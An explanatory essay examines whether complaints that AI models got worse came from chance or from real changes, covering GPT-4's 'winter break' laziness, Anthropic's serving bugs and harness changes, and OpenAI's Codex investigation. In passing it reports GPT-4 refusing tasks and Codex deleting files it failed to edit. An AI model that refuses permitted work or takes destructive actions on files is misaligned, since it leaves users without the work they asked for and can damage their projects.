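In late November 2023, some users found that GPT-4 was refusing tasks or giving simplified results. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but said it had not updated the model since November 11, according to Creative Collaboration's *As ChatGPT gets "lazy," people test "winter break hypothesis" as the cause* (2023). One theory was that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. ChatGPT's system prompt included the date, which the model would need to imitate this pattern.

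Rob Lynch, a developer, tested whether the month given in the system prompt affected the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies. Lynch sent the same programming task many times, with the month set to either May or December, and collected 477 replies for each. In the results that Willison (2023) quoted, the replies averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, which compares two averages relative to the variation around them, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance if the month had no effect.

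Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths were not normally distributed, and found no significant difference with a more suitable test. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports a repeat by an unnamed user, probably Arawjo, with 80 replies for each month and a t-test p-value of about 0.089.

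This repeat was too small to settle the question. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With that much variation, a t-test on 80 replies for each month would miss a true difference of 212 characters about 44% of the time. A t-test on averages of 477 replies also usually works well even when the individual lengths are skewed, which weakens the objection about the normal distribution. The date may have had a real effect on this task, but Lynch used only one prompt, so the results don't show whether other tasks were affected.

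Even if the effect was real, it was too small to explain the complaints. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that Arawjo also made this point. With a difference of 5% and so much variation between replies, a December reply would be shorter than a May reply about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month made no difference. No user could notice that. A slightly shorter program is also a very different problem from a refusal to finish the job. Some refusals may have been normal for GPT-4, since a user had complained about its laziness in June. The trend could then have led people to notice and report refusals they would have ignored before.

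### A function that passed one day and failed the next

Researchers can also mistake an unlucky sample for a change. In *Test Before You Deploy* (April 2026), Chishti, Oyinloye and Li described a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote on two consecutive days. The first version passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They wrote that this suggested "silent infrastructure changes". Claude Sonnet 4.5's output was stable on both days.

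If a model writes a correct function with probability p each time, the chance of a pass followed by a failure is p(1 − p), which is 9% when p = 0.9. If the researchers had tried each of their 25 prompts once a day for two days, they would have had a 91% chance of seeing at least one pass turn into a failure on an unchanged service. Even with p = 0.98, the chance would be 39%. Sonnet 4.5's stability also does little to rule out chance, because an unchanged model with p = 0.9 passes twice in a row 81% of the time.

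The researchers ran each prompt by hand through the web interface, three to five times in total, but didn't report how many times the function passed or failed on either day. They found that identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, and listed normal randomness as a possible cause. The results for this one function aren't good evidence of a silent change, although such changes do happen, and the paper cites Anthropic's routing bug as an example.

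Coding agents often solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran unchanged agents 60,000 times on a set of 500 software problems. With the model Devstral-2, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded (pass@5) was 76.2%, and the chance that all five succeeded was 49.1%. Five attempts therefore produced both successes and failures on about 27% of the problems. Two runs of an agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

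Partial scores can vary just as much. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A single comparison can even hide a real improvement. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents based on a smaller and a larger model from the same family improve a program that predicts flight delays. The larger model did better on average, but the smaller one did better in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

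A few more attempts at the database function would have been much more informative. If Sonnet 4 had passed five times out of five on the first day and failed five times out of five on the second, chance would have been a poor explanation. An unchanged model with pass rate p produces that sequence with probability p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is at most about 0.1%.

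## Reports traced to faults in the serving system

Served models sometimes change without notice. The best-documented cases affected Claude in August and September 2025, and Anthropic eventually traced them to three faults in the systems that run the model. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the token probabilities, and the third sometimes removed the most probable token before sampling.

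### Requests sent to the wrong servers

The first fault, the misrouting described earlier, began on August 5. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once, and its router started sending some ordinary, short requests to them. At first it misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers accidentally raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

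Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted replies were. Suppose that 10% of replies are bad on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the share of bad replies would rise from 10% to 10.3%, and 4% of the bad replies would come from the wrong servers. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, 16.4% of replies would be bad, and about half of those would come from the wrong servers. On these assumptions, most of the bad replies that Sonnet 4 users received in early August were due to chance, even though the service had a real fault.

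However, the people with the strongest complaints were probably not typical, because the "sticky" routing concentrated the failures on a few users. If the router had picked a server independently for each request, only about one user in 20,000 would have had at least five of 50 requests sent to the wrong type of server. If it had kept each user on the first server it picked, one user in 125 would have had all 50 requests misrouted. The actual routing was somewhere between these two cases.

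Misrouting was much less common on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which also offer Claude. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected fewer than one in 250,000 requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either platform. A Bedrock customer who noticed worse replies from Claude that August was therefore very unlikely to have encountered any of the three faults.

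### Corrupted token probabilities

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the software then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code.

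Here the sampler worked correctly but drew from the wrong probabilities. Lowering the temperature would not have reliably helped, because the corrupted token could be among the most probable.

A stray Thai word in an English conversation is much better evidence of a fault than a clumsy function or a wrong fact. A working service produces clumsy functions every day, but it should almost never switch to Thai, so even a handful of such reports would justify an investigation.

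The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic undid the change on September 2. Anthropic published its first notice on August 29, and IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces it. In the notice, Anthropic attributed "lower intelligence, malformed responses" and trouble with tools in Claude Code to a rollout of the inference stack, the software that runs the model. The notice probably describes this fault, since the models and dates match, but it covered only the two Opus models. A Sonnet 4 user who read it could have concluded that their own bad replies were due to chance, when the same fault was still affecting Sonnet 4.

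### The sampler that dropped the best token

The third fault was in the sampler. Claude's sampler uses top-p, usually set to 0.99 or 0.999, so it has to find the most probable tokens. This is hard because the model is spread over tens of chips, and each chip holds only some of the probabilities.

The problem began with the use of two number formats. Claude's models compute token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that handles these calculations is built for fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, can therefore save time by converting some steps to fp32 while leaving others in bf16.

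Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. In fp32 the first is higher, but in bf16 both round to about 0.4004, so a step that has to choose between them might pick the second. Two parts of the program can then rank different tokens first. Anthropic found that this mismatch sometimes removed the most probable token from the draw.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the sampler occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision and rewrote the sampling code. They deployed the new code on August 26 (Anthropic's account also gives the date as August 25) and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

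But the workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k. It was supposed to err only on the least probable tokens it kept, which the sampler would rarely draw. But it sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Without the workaround, these errors reached users.

The bug was very hard to reproduce. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. On TPUs, the bug's behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, as it can when the service works properly.

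The harm from losing the top token depends on where in the reply it happens. If three wordings have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, losing the first only changes the phrasing. But when the model gives 99% to a closing bracket, losing that token forces the sampler to choose from the remaining 1%, and the code will probably break. The fault is also more likely to occur during a long task than a short one, so a test with short answers could easily miss it even if most programmers would run into it.

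Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for that model on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. The evidence for Sonnet 4 is weaker. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed some Sonnet 4 requests as affected in a September 9 notice, but the company later wrote that it could not reproduce the bug on that model and had undone the change as a precaution.

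Anthropic permanently fixed the fault by switching to exact top-k, which it found was much less slow than before, and by running more of the calculation in fp32. The fix also slightly changed how the model samples its replies, since it can alter which tokens near the top-p limit are kept. Anthropic therefore advised that a few customers might benefit from choosing a new top-p value.

### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

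Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. The public learned about the misrouting on September 9, five weeks after it began.

The early delay is understandable because the effect was small. Under the assumptions above, misrouting at first raised the share of bad replies by about 0.3 percentage points. If each question in a test of 1,000 has a 10% chance of a bad reply, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so one run could not have revealed the problem. The same calculation gives a rise of 6.4 points in the worst hour, which the test would have shown clearly, but only if its questions went through the live router. Anthropic already tested its systems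 regularly, and afterwards it promised to run tests continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one.

Anthropic's tests also missed the faults because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message, correct the line and pass the test. The benchmark then records a success, although a user watching the session would have seen a sloppy first attempt. Anthropic also tries changes on a small "canary" group of users before a full release, but a fault that depends on batch size may hardly appear in a small group.

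The company's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the failures people were complaining about. The evidence they could see was contradictory because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms.

Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change. The timing was a fairly clear clue in hindsight, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine. It also published its notice about Opus that day, which may have prompted some of the new complaints. Todd Underwood, the company's head of reliability, said in a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* that there had also been capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August, before these faults came to light.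 People who were already annoyed about outages may have been quicker to report a bad reply.

The software developer Mike Hearn, also in InfoQ, made the more basic criticism that Anthropic apparently lacked unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code, and planned to rely even more on evaluations of the whole model. For the top-k fault this is a good point. A unit test can check whether a program has picked the 40 largest numbers from a list by running the exact and approximate versions on the same list and comparing the results. This involves no sampling variance, and nobody has to judge thousands of random replies. However, this bug came and went with the batch size and the surrounding operations, so a test of top-k by itself might have passed unless it ran under the same conditions as the live service.

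### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025. Its engineers had seen no immediate sign of a decline in their own use of the tool or in their main product statistics, but complaints kept coming. A small team then spent a working week solely on thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one. In the report of October 31, Tibo wrote that they had found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, but had found several smaller problems and some changes in how people used Codex.

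Before the week began, all OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers used. OpenAI also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the reply, and the engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Tracing complaints to hardware is a good way to separate faults from chance. If sampling variance caused all the complaints, hardware that handles 5% of requests should account for about 5 of every 100 complaints, and the chance of it accounting for 15 or more would be below one in a thousand.

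OpenAI tested each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some of the older machines. Data on whether people kept using Codex gave this finding some support. OpenAI removed the older machines from service. Tibo gave no figures for the loss in quality or the number of requests these machines had handled, so it isn't possible to work out how many complaints they caused.

The second problem came from compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation nears the limit, the software has the model summarize it, clears the old text and continues from the summary. Each summary loses some detail. If each round kept 90% of the important details left by the previous one, 59% would remain after five rounds. In OpenAI's tests, performance fell as the number of compactions in a session grew.

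More and more sessions were using compaction, so the average user could have been getting worse results even with the same model and software. A programmer on a long project would see Codex stop following decisions it had followed an hour before. This decline is real, and starting a new conversation would fix it, but retrying the request in the same conversation would not. OpenAI changed the software to avoid making summaries of summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

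The third problem was in the sampler. In constrained sampling, the software sets the probability of any token that doesn't fit a required format to zero. For instance, if the output has to be a number, the sampler can choose only digits, even if the model gave "about" a higher probability. A subtle bug in OpenAI's version produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from. When the model continued from these sequences, it sometimes switched languages in the middle of a sentence. In one example, an explanation of some code began in English and ended in Korean.

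OpenAI estimated that this bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users could easily recognize the symptom, as with Claude's stray Thai, so these complaints were probably accurate. But the bug was much too rare to explain a general impression that Codex had got worse.

The team also noticed odd behavior in the model itself. When it failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which could cause serious problems if it was interrupted halfway. It also repeated slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. Users reported that Codex had become slower, although measured response times had generally improved.

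Much of the engineers' work was ruling out possible causes. They reviewed more than 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model and compared the exact tokens that had passed through it over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, which further analysis showed had no effect on performance. Web search and two months of prompt changes did not explain a decline either.

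These negative results make a large, general decline unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one, because Tibo did not report the smallest change the tests could detect. The confirmed faults were slight or rare. The other complaints could have come from longer and more complicated sessions, from expectations raised by the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September, or from bad luck. OpenAI did not estimate how much each contributed.

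### A slowdown the search had missed

At least one fault was still in Codex when OpenAI published its report. An outside developer, John Zachary Fitch, traced it in January 2026. The fault was in the program that runs on the customer's computer, not on OpenAI's servers, and it slowed down the tools the model used.

Codex often runs other programs, for example to analyse data. These programs find fast mathematical libraries through environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to another. From version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025, Codex deleted some of these variables as it started. A program that Codex ran might then fail to find the fast library and use a slow one without an error message. The same program ran at full speed when the user started it directly.

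In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch measured one such calculation, which took about 11 times as long with the fault (2.71 seconds) as without it (0.239 seconds). Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for programs that could no longer use the computer's graphics chip, but gives no individual timings for these. The fault affected only some setups, mostly those of people doing scientific or machine-learning work.

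Fitch opened a report on GitHub on January 8, and OpenAI accepted its main finding and merged a correction the next day. In the notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanked Fitch for the investigation and described slowdowns of more than ten times. In *fix*, the note accompanying the correction, OpenAI explained that it had been deleting the variables as a security precaution, not because of any known security problem. The precaution did not run in the debug versions that developers use to look for errors, which may help explain why nobody at OpenAI noticed the slowdowns.

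Parts of Fitch's account go beyond this evidence. Fitch writes that a specialized team at OpenAI investigated for weeks and gave up without finding the cause. Tibo described about one week of concentrated work, mainly on the quality of Codex's results rather than the speed of customers' programs. Tibo's team compared every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including the first faulty one, and found no loss of quality, as one would expect if the fault slowed tools but did not change the answers.

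The fault therefore explains few of the complaints that Codex was giving worse answers, and it began too late to explain the first ones, which appeared around September 15. It might have made some results worse if the model stopped slow calculations before they finished, but neither Fitch nor OpenAI measured this. The case still shows that a careful investigation can miss a fault that some users have correctly noticed, as they did when Codex became much slower at certain tasks for about 100 days.

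### A broken sampler is a real change

Claude's top-k fault changed the distribution of replies, as a badly chosen temperature would, so its effect would not average out over many requests. That distinguishes it from sampling variance, although people could reasonably call it a sampling problem because it affected how the software chose tokens. To a single user, it could still have felt like bad luck, because a second attempt could easily succeed.

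Extra information about each reply, such as its token count, can sometimes help distinguish a fault from sampling variance. In June 2026, a developer called vguptaa45 reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often stopped reasoning after exactly 516 tokens when used in Codex. According to *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026), the developer found 3,363 such cases in 390,195 responses. Another user then ran the same hard problem ten times. The four attempts that stopped at 516 tokens were all wrong, while the six that used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens were all right.

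Without the token counts, the results would look like those of a model that solves the problem 60% of the time, but the counts suggest two different kinds of run. If the stopping point were unrelated to success, the four wrong answers would match the four short runs exactly only once in 210 times. The short runs could still be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause, for example if the model stopped early whenever it wrongly judged the task to be easy. This would fit with the report that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt restored normal reasoning. Users suspected that OpenAI was dividing the reasoning into fixed blocks, because 516 is close to 512, a round number in computing. The developer did not claim to have proved this, and OpenAI had given no official cause by early July.

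It isn't clear whether the 516-token stops came from a fault in the serving system or from something GPT-5.5 had learned. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI fixed two issues in May that could explain worse results from GPT-5.5 in Codex. The stops continued in June, so those fixes evidently did not remove them.

A company can also switch a user to a weaker model on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when automated monitors detected possible hacking, OpenAI sent requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The monitors sometimes flagged legitimate work. In the forum post *Ask HN* (2026), a customer who had been working since the morning noticed that Codex suddenly felt different and much slower in the afternoon. The customer turned on detailed logs and found a line showing that GPT-5.2 was answering, which would otherwise have taken many repeated requests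 to establish.

Most users have no such log for faults inside the servers, so they depend on the company's own account. Both main investigations come from the companies whose products were under suspicion. Their admissions of fault are fairly convincing, since they were embarrassing to make and Anthropic published enough technical detail for outside engineers to criticize. Their claims about what did not happen deserve more caution. Anthropic wrote that infrastructure bugs "alone" caused the problems users had reported, and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check either statement, and the first is probably too strong. Only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in early August, so many users who complained about bad replies must have received them from servers that were working correctly.

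Fitch could check the Codex program because OpenAI publishes its code. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the top-k fault that way. Users helped by describing what they saw, but only Anthropic's engineers could compare the sampler's choices with the probabilities it had received.

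## Reports traced to changes around the model

A company can also make replies worse while its servers and sampler work as intended, by changing the model's instructions, how much of the conversation it receives, how long it reasons by default, or which snapshot a product uses. Players of the text adventure AI Dungeon complained about changes they couldn't see as early as 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

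### AI Dungeon, 2020–2021

Latitude's game AI Dungeon used OpenAI's models to continue each player's story. Paying players could choose Dragon, a version of GPT-3 further trained on text adventures, while others used a weaker model called Griffin. The writer Gwern, who had direct access to GPT-3, warned people not to judge the model by the game.

The game sent the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of a story, cut replies off at certain points, blocked some tokens and adjusted the model's scores before sampling. If a player began with a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first reply, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. Someone who typed in one question to test GPT-3 was therefore testing GPT-2, its much weaker predecessor. A player who kept going would probably have seen better replies from the second turn on, and could easily have attributed the improvement to luck.

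Players also had no best-of option. Gwern considered this a serious loss for hard questions with one right answer, but found that best-of made GPT-3's poetry more repetitive. A storytelling game may therefore have lost little without it. The missing option could explain why the game gave worse answers than OpenAI's own interface, but not a sudden decline, because players had never had it.

The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis asked the game many questions, looking for ones GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. Gwern presents this as a warning about the game, but some of the improvement may have been chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and someone keeps only the questions it failed, the same model will solve about half of those on a second try.

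At the end of July 2020, many players noticed a sudden drop in quality. In a Reddit thread started by PurdSurv, one player wrote that Dragon had followed almost any kind of story well until about 16 hours earlier. Now a character who went to visit the king would become the king. This player then started five standard scenarios, and in four of them the character died within three actions. The player didn't say how often characters had died that quickly before, but if it was one game in five, four or more such deaths in five games would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

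The timing is better evidence, because several players dated the change to the same day or two, which chance would not produce. Their settings don't explain it either. PurdSurv had kept the game's randomness slider, presumably the temperature, at 1.0 throughout, and found that lowering it only made Dragon repeat itself more.

A developer of the game soon replied in the thread that the cause looked like an engine change at OpenAI. The patch notes also attributed the loss of quality to OpenAI's engine and described it as unintended. Neither specified the change, so it could have involved the weights, the sampler or something else. According to a player who had asked the developer, Latitude had also reduced the game's memory limit by mistake, which may have caused some of the forgetfulness. One player who had just started a free trial noticed nothing wrong, but had no earlier stories for comparison.

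Gwern reports that the most dramatic drop came in March 2021, after another change that players could not see. Nobody seems to have published its cause. In May, a player examined the text that Latitude had used to train Dragon and found it badly written and full of objectionable content. Gwern blames this text for many of Dragon's lasting faults, such as characters who kept intruding on stories, but those faults had been there from the start, so they can't explain a sudden drop. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company's later account of 2021, describes rushed content filters, wrongful bans and a new model trained without the unsafe text, but doesn't mention the March drop. Either company may have caused it, and without counts from before and after, we can't tell how much worse the stories really became.

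### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI offered dated snapshots of GPT-4, so outsiders could directly compare old and new versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They used the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.

The table shows four of their eight tasks. One task was to count the happy numbers in a short range. A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.

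| Task and measure | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers: correct | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Writing code: runs as sent and passes tests | 50 | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 100 | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |

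GPT-4 also gave opinions much less often. It answered 97.6% of 1,506 survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. Its score on a medical exam fell slightly, from 86.6% to 82.4%, while its score on questions that required searching Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

Sampling variance can't explain the largest of these gaps. When a model answers each of n questions once, random drawing adds the most noise if every answer is a coin toss. Even then, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard deviation of only:

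√(0.5/n)

The standard deviation of the difference between two samples is at most 10 percentage points for the 50 coding problems and 2.2 points for the 1,000 prime-number questions. The 42-point fall in working code is therefore at least 4.2 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in 30,000 comparisons. The 33-point fall on prime numbers is nearly 15 standard deviations. The real noise was probably smaller, because the temperature was 0.1. But the rise in GPT-3.5's answers to sensitive questions, from 2 to 8 out of 100, could well be luck.

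Chen and colleagues also measured the noise by running the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but 27% differed between March and June.

The prompt for the prime-number questions told GPT-4 to think step by step. Its replies averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only its answer. Without the instruction to reason, the March version's accuracy was only 59.6%, so most of its lead over the June version came from following that instruction.

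### Did GPT-4 get worse or just behave differently?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but no loss of capability, although many people had taken it as proof of decline. A model gets its capabilities mainly from its long and expensive initial training, which companies don't repeat. Companies regularly fine-tune the model afterwards. This cheaper training affects which of those capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt, so its behaviour can change a lot while its capabilities stay about the same.

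The coding result supports their argument. The June version had begun to surround its code with marks that chat apps use to format it. The researchers submitted each reply unedited to an automatic judge, which rejected it because of the marks. The original paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

The prime-number test had a worse flaw. Its original 500 numbers were all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Even when a version wrote out its reasoning, it usually listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. Narayanan and Kapoor considered all four models equally bad at the task.

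Chen and colleagues addressed both points in a revised version. When they removed the extra text around the code, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. They still considered the formatting a fault, since the prompt had asked for code only. A person copying code from a chat window may have found the June version better, while a developer whose program ran each reply automatically would have seen it fail nine times out of ten. The apparent improvement in the code could still be chance, since the test used only 50 problems.

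They also added 500 composite numbers, which gave the scores in the table. These scores show that the March version did more than always guess "prime", but not that it could test whether a number was prime. The new composites were picked at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only those three divisors and called every other number prime would score about 91%, more than the March version did. Narayanan and Kapoor had made their composites harder by excluding numbers with any factor below 30.

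A model's score on this task depends heavily on the mix of numbers. A model that always answers "composite" would score 0% on the original test, 50% on the revised one, and 89% on numbers picked at random from the range, most of which are composite. A large drop on one test can therefore come from a change that many users would never notice, or would even welcome. Formatting also contributed a lot to the improvement on the Wikipedia questions. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the search software couldn't read.

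The change in behaviour was still real, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because prompts and programs that used to work may stop working. OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months, so developers could postpone the change but not avoid it.

The study is weaker evidence about the complaints from ChatGPT users. It tested snapshots through OpenAI's developer interface, with short prompts and a low temperature, and nobody checked whether the people complaining had run into the same changes. It also does not support the popular theory that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not suggesting this.

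### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
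| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change on purpose. It lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the tool and later made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default after customers said they would rather have better results and choose lower effort for simple tasks themselves.

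Some customers had missed the announcement. One wrote in an online discussion that they had lost about a day of work before learning of the new default, and had not had a terrible session since setting the effort to maximum. The setting probably helped, but someone who changes a setting after an unusually bad day will often see better results the next day anyway.

The second change affected Claude's reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the reasons for earlier edits remain available at each later step. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic decided to clear this reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software instead cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and it became repetitive and made odd choices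 of tools.

A programmer who came back from a long lunch could therefore find that Claude had become forgetful, and the problem would have lasted until they started a new session. An unlucky early token can also affect the rest of a session, so one bad session could not have revealed the bug. A user who compared many sessions might have noticed that the trouble always began after a break. The bug also made the servers process more text from scratch, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

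The third change was a new instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one test, the instruction had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

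A loss of this size is hard to distinguish from noise. If a model solves 80% of tasks, the difference between two single runs of 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic also looked at several lines of the prompt and several tests, and the largest drop among many comparisons is likely to be partly due to chance. Both models showed the same drop, which makes a real effect more likely. Removing the line was sensible either way, since doing so had little downside.

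### Why Anthropic's tests missed the changes

The earlier tests had not included the one that showed the 3% drop. The deletion bug was harder to find because it appeared only in sessions left idle, and automated tests usually run without a break. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the staff's own use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments also complicated the search. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

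Many Anthropic employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. The company promised that more of them would switch to the public build, much as OpenAI had done with Codex the previous October. Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt and to release risky changes gradually.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The three changes can't explain problems that began before March 4. They also can't explain problems that began between April 10 and April 16 for users who had installed the latest version, because none of the changes was active for those users then.

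According to Anthropic, its API, which developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected. A developer who sent the same tasks to the same model through the API, with a fixed effort setting and system prompt, should have seen no decline. Such a test would have been a good way to separate a problem in Claude Code from one in the model, but a steady score would not have proved that Claude Code users were imagining a decline.

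Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This fits its account if "models" means the weights, but the company had knowingly accepted slightly worse results from the product in exchange for speed. For a customer who left the setting alone, a model that thinks less by default is hardly different from a worse model.

### The audit of 6,852 sessions

The best-known outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, the director of AMD's AI group. On April 2, 2026, Laurenzo filed a GitHub report titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). The report received more than 2,200 reactions. Its analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, such as opening or editing a file.

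*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a detailed text with the same totals. It attributes the logs to a single programmer called Ben, so the sessions were apparently not Laurenzo's own. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis.

The main finding was that Claude had begun to edit code without reading enough of it first:

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to March 23 |
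|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Chance is a poor explanation for these differences. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the second. Edits in the same session resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent edits, but a fivefold rise that lasts for weeks is still far too large to be chance. Something about these sessions had changed, though the audit is much less convincing about what it was.

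A change in how the programmer worked may be one cause. In February, Ben ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, this grew to between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. According to the text, the model caused much of that increase, but the new projects and parallel agents could also have changed how often Claude read a file before editing it.

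The "good" period used as the baseline is also only two weeks long, because most of Ben's January logs had been lost. Within it, files read per edit were already falling, from 21.8 in the first few days to 6.3 and then 5.2 in the following weeks. The figure reached 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of Anthropic's three changes. From the week of March 2 to the end of the month, it fell only from 2.5 to 1.6. The changes Anthropic described therefore can't have caused most of this decline.

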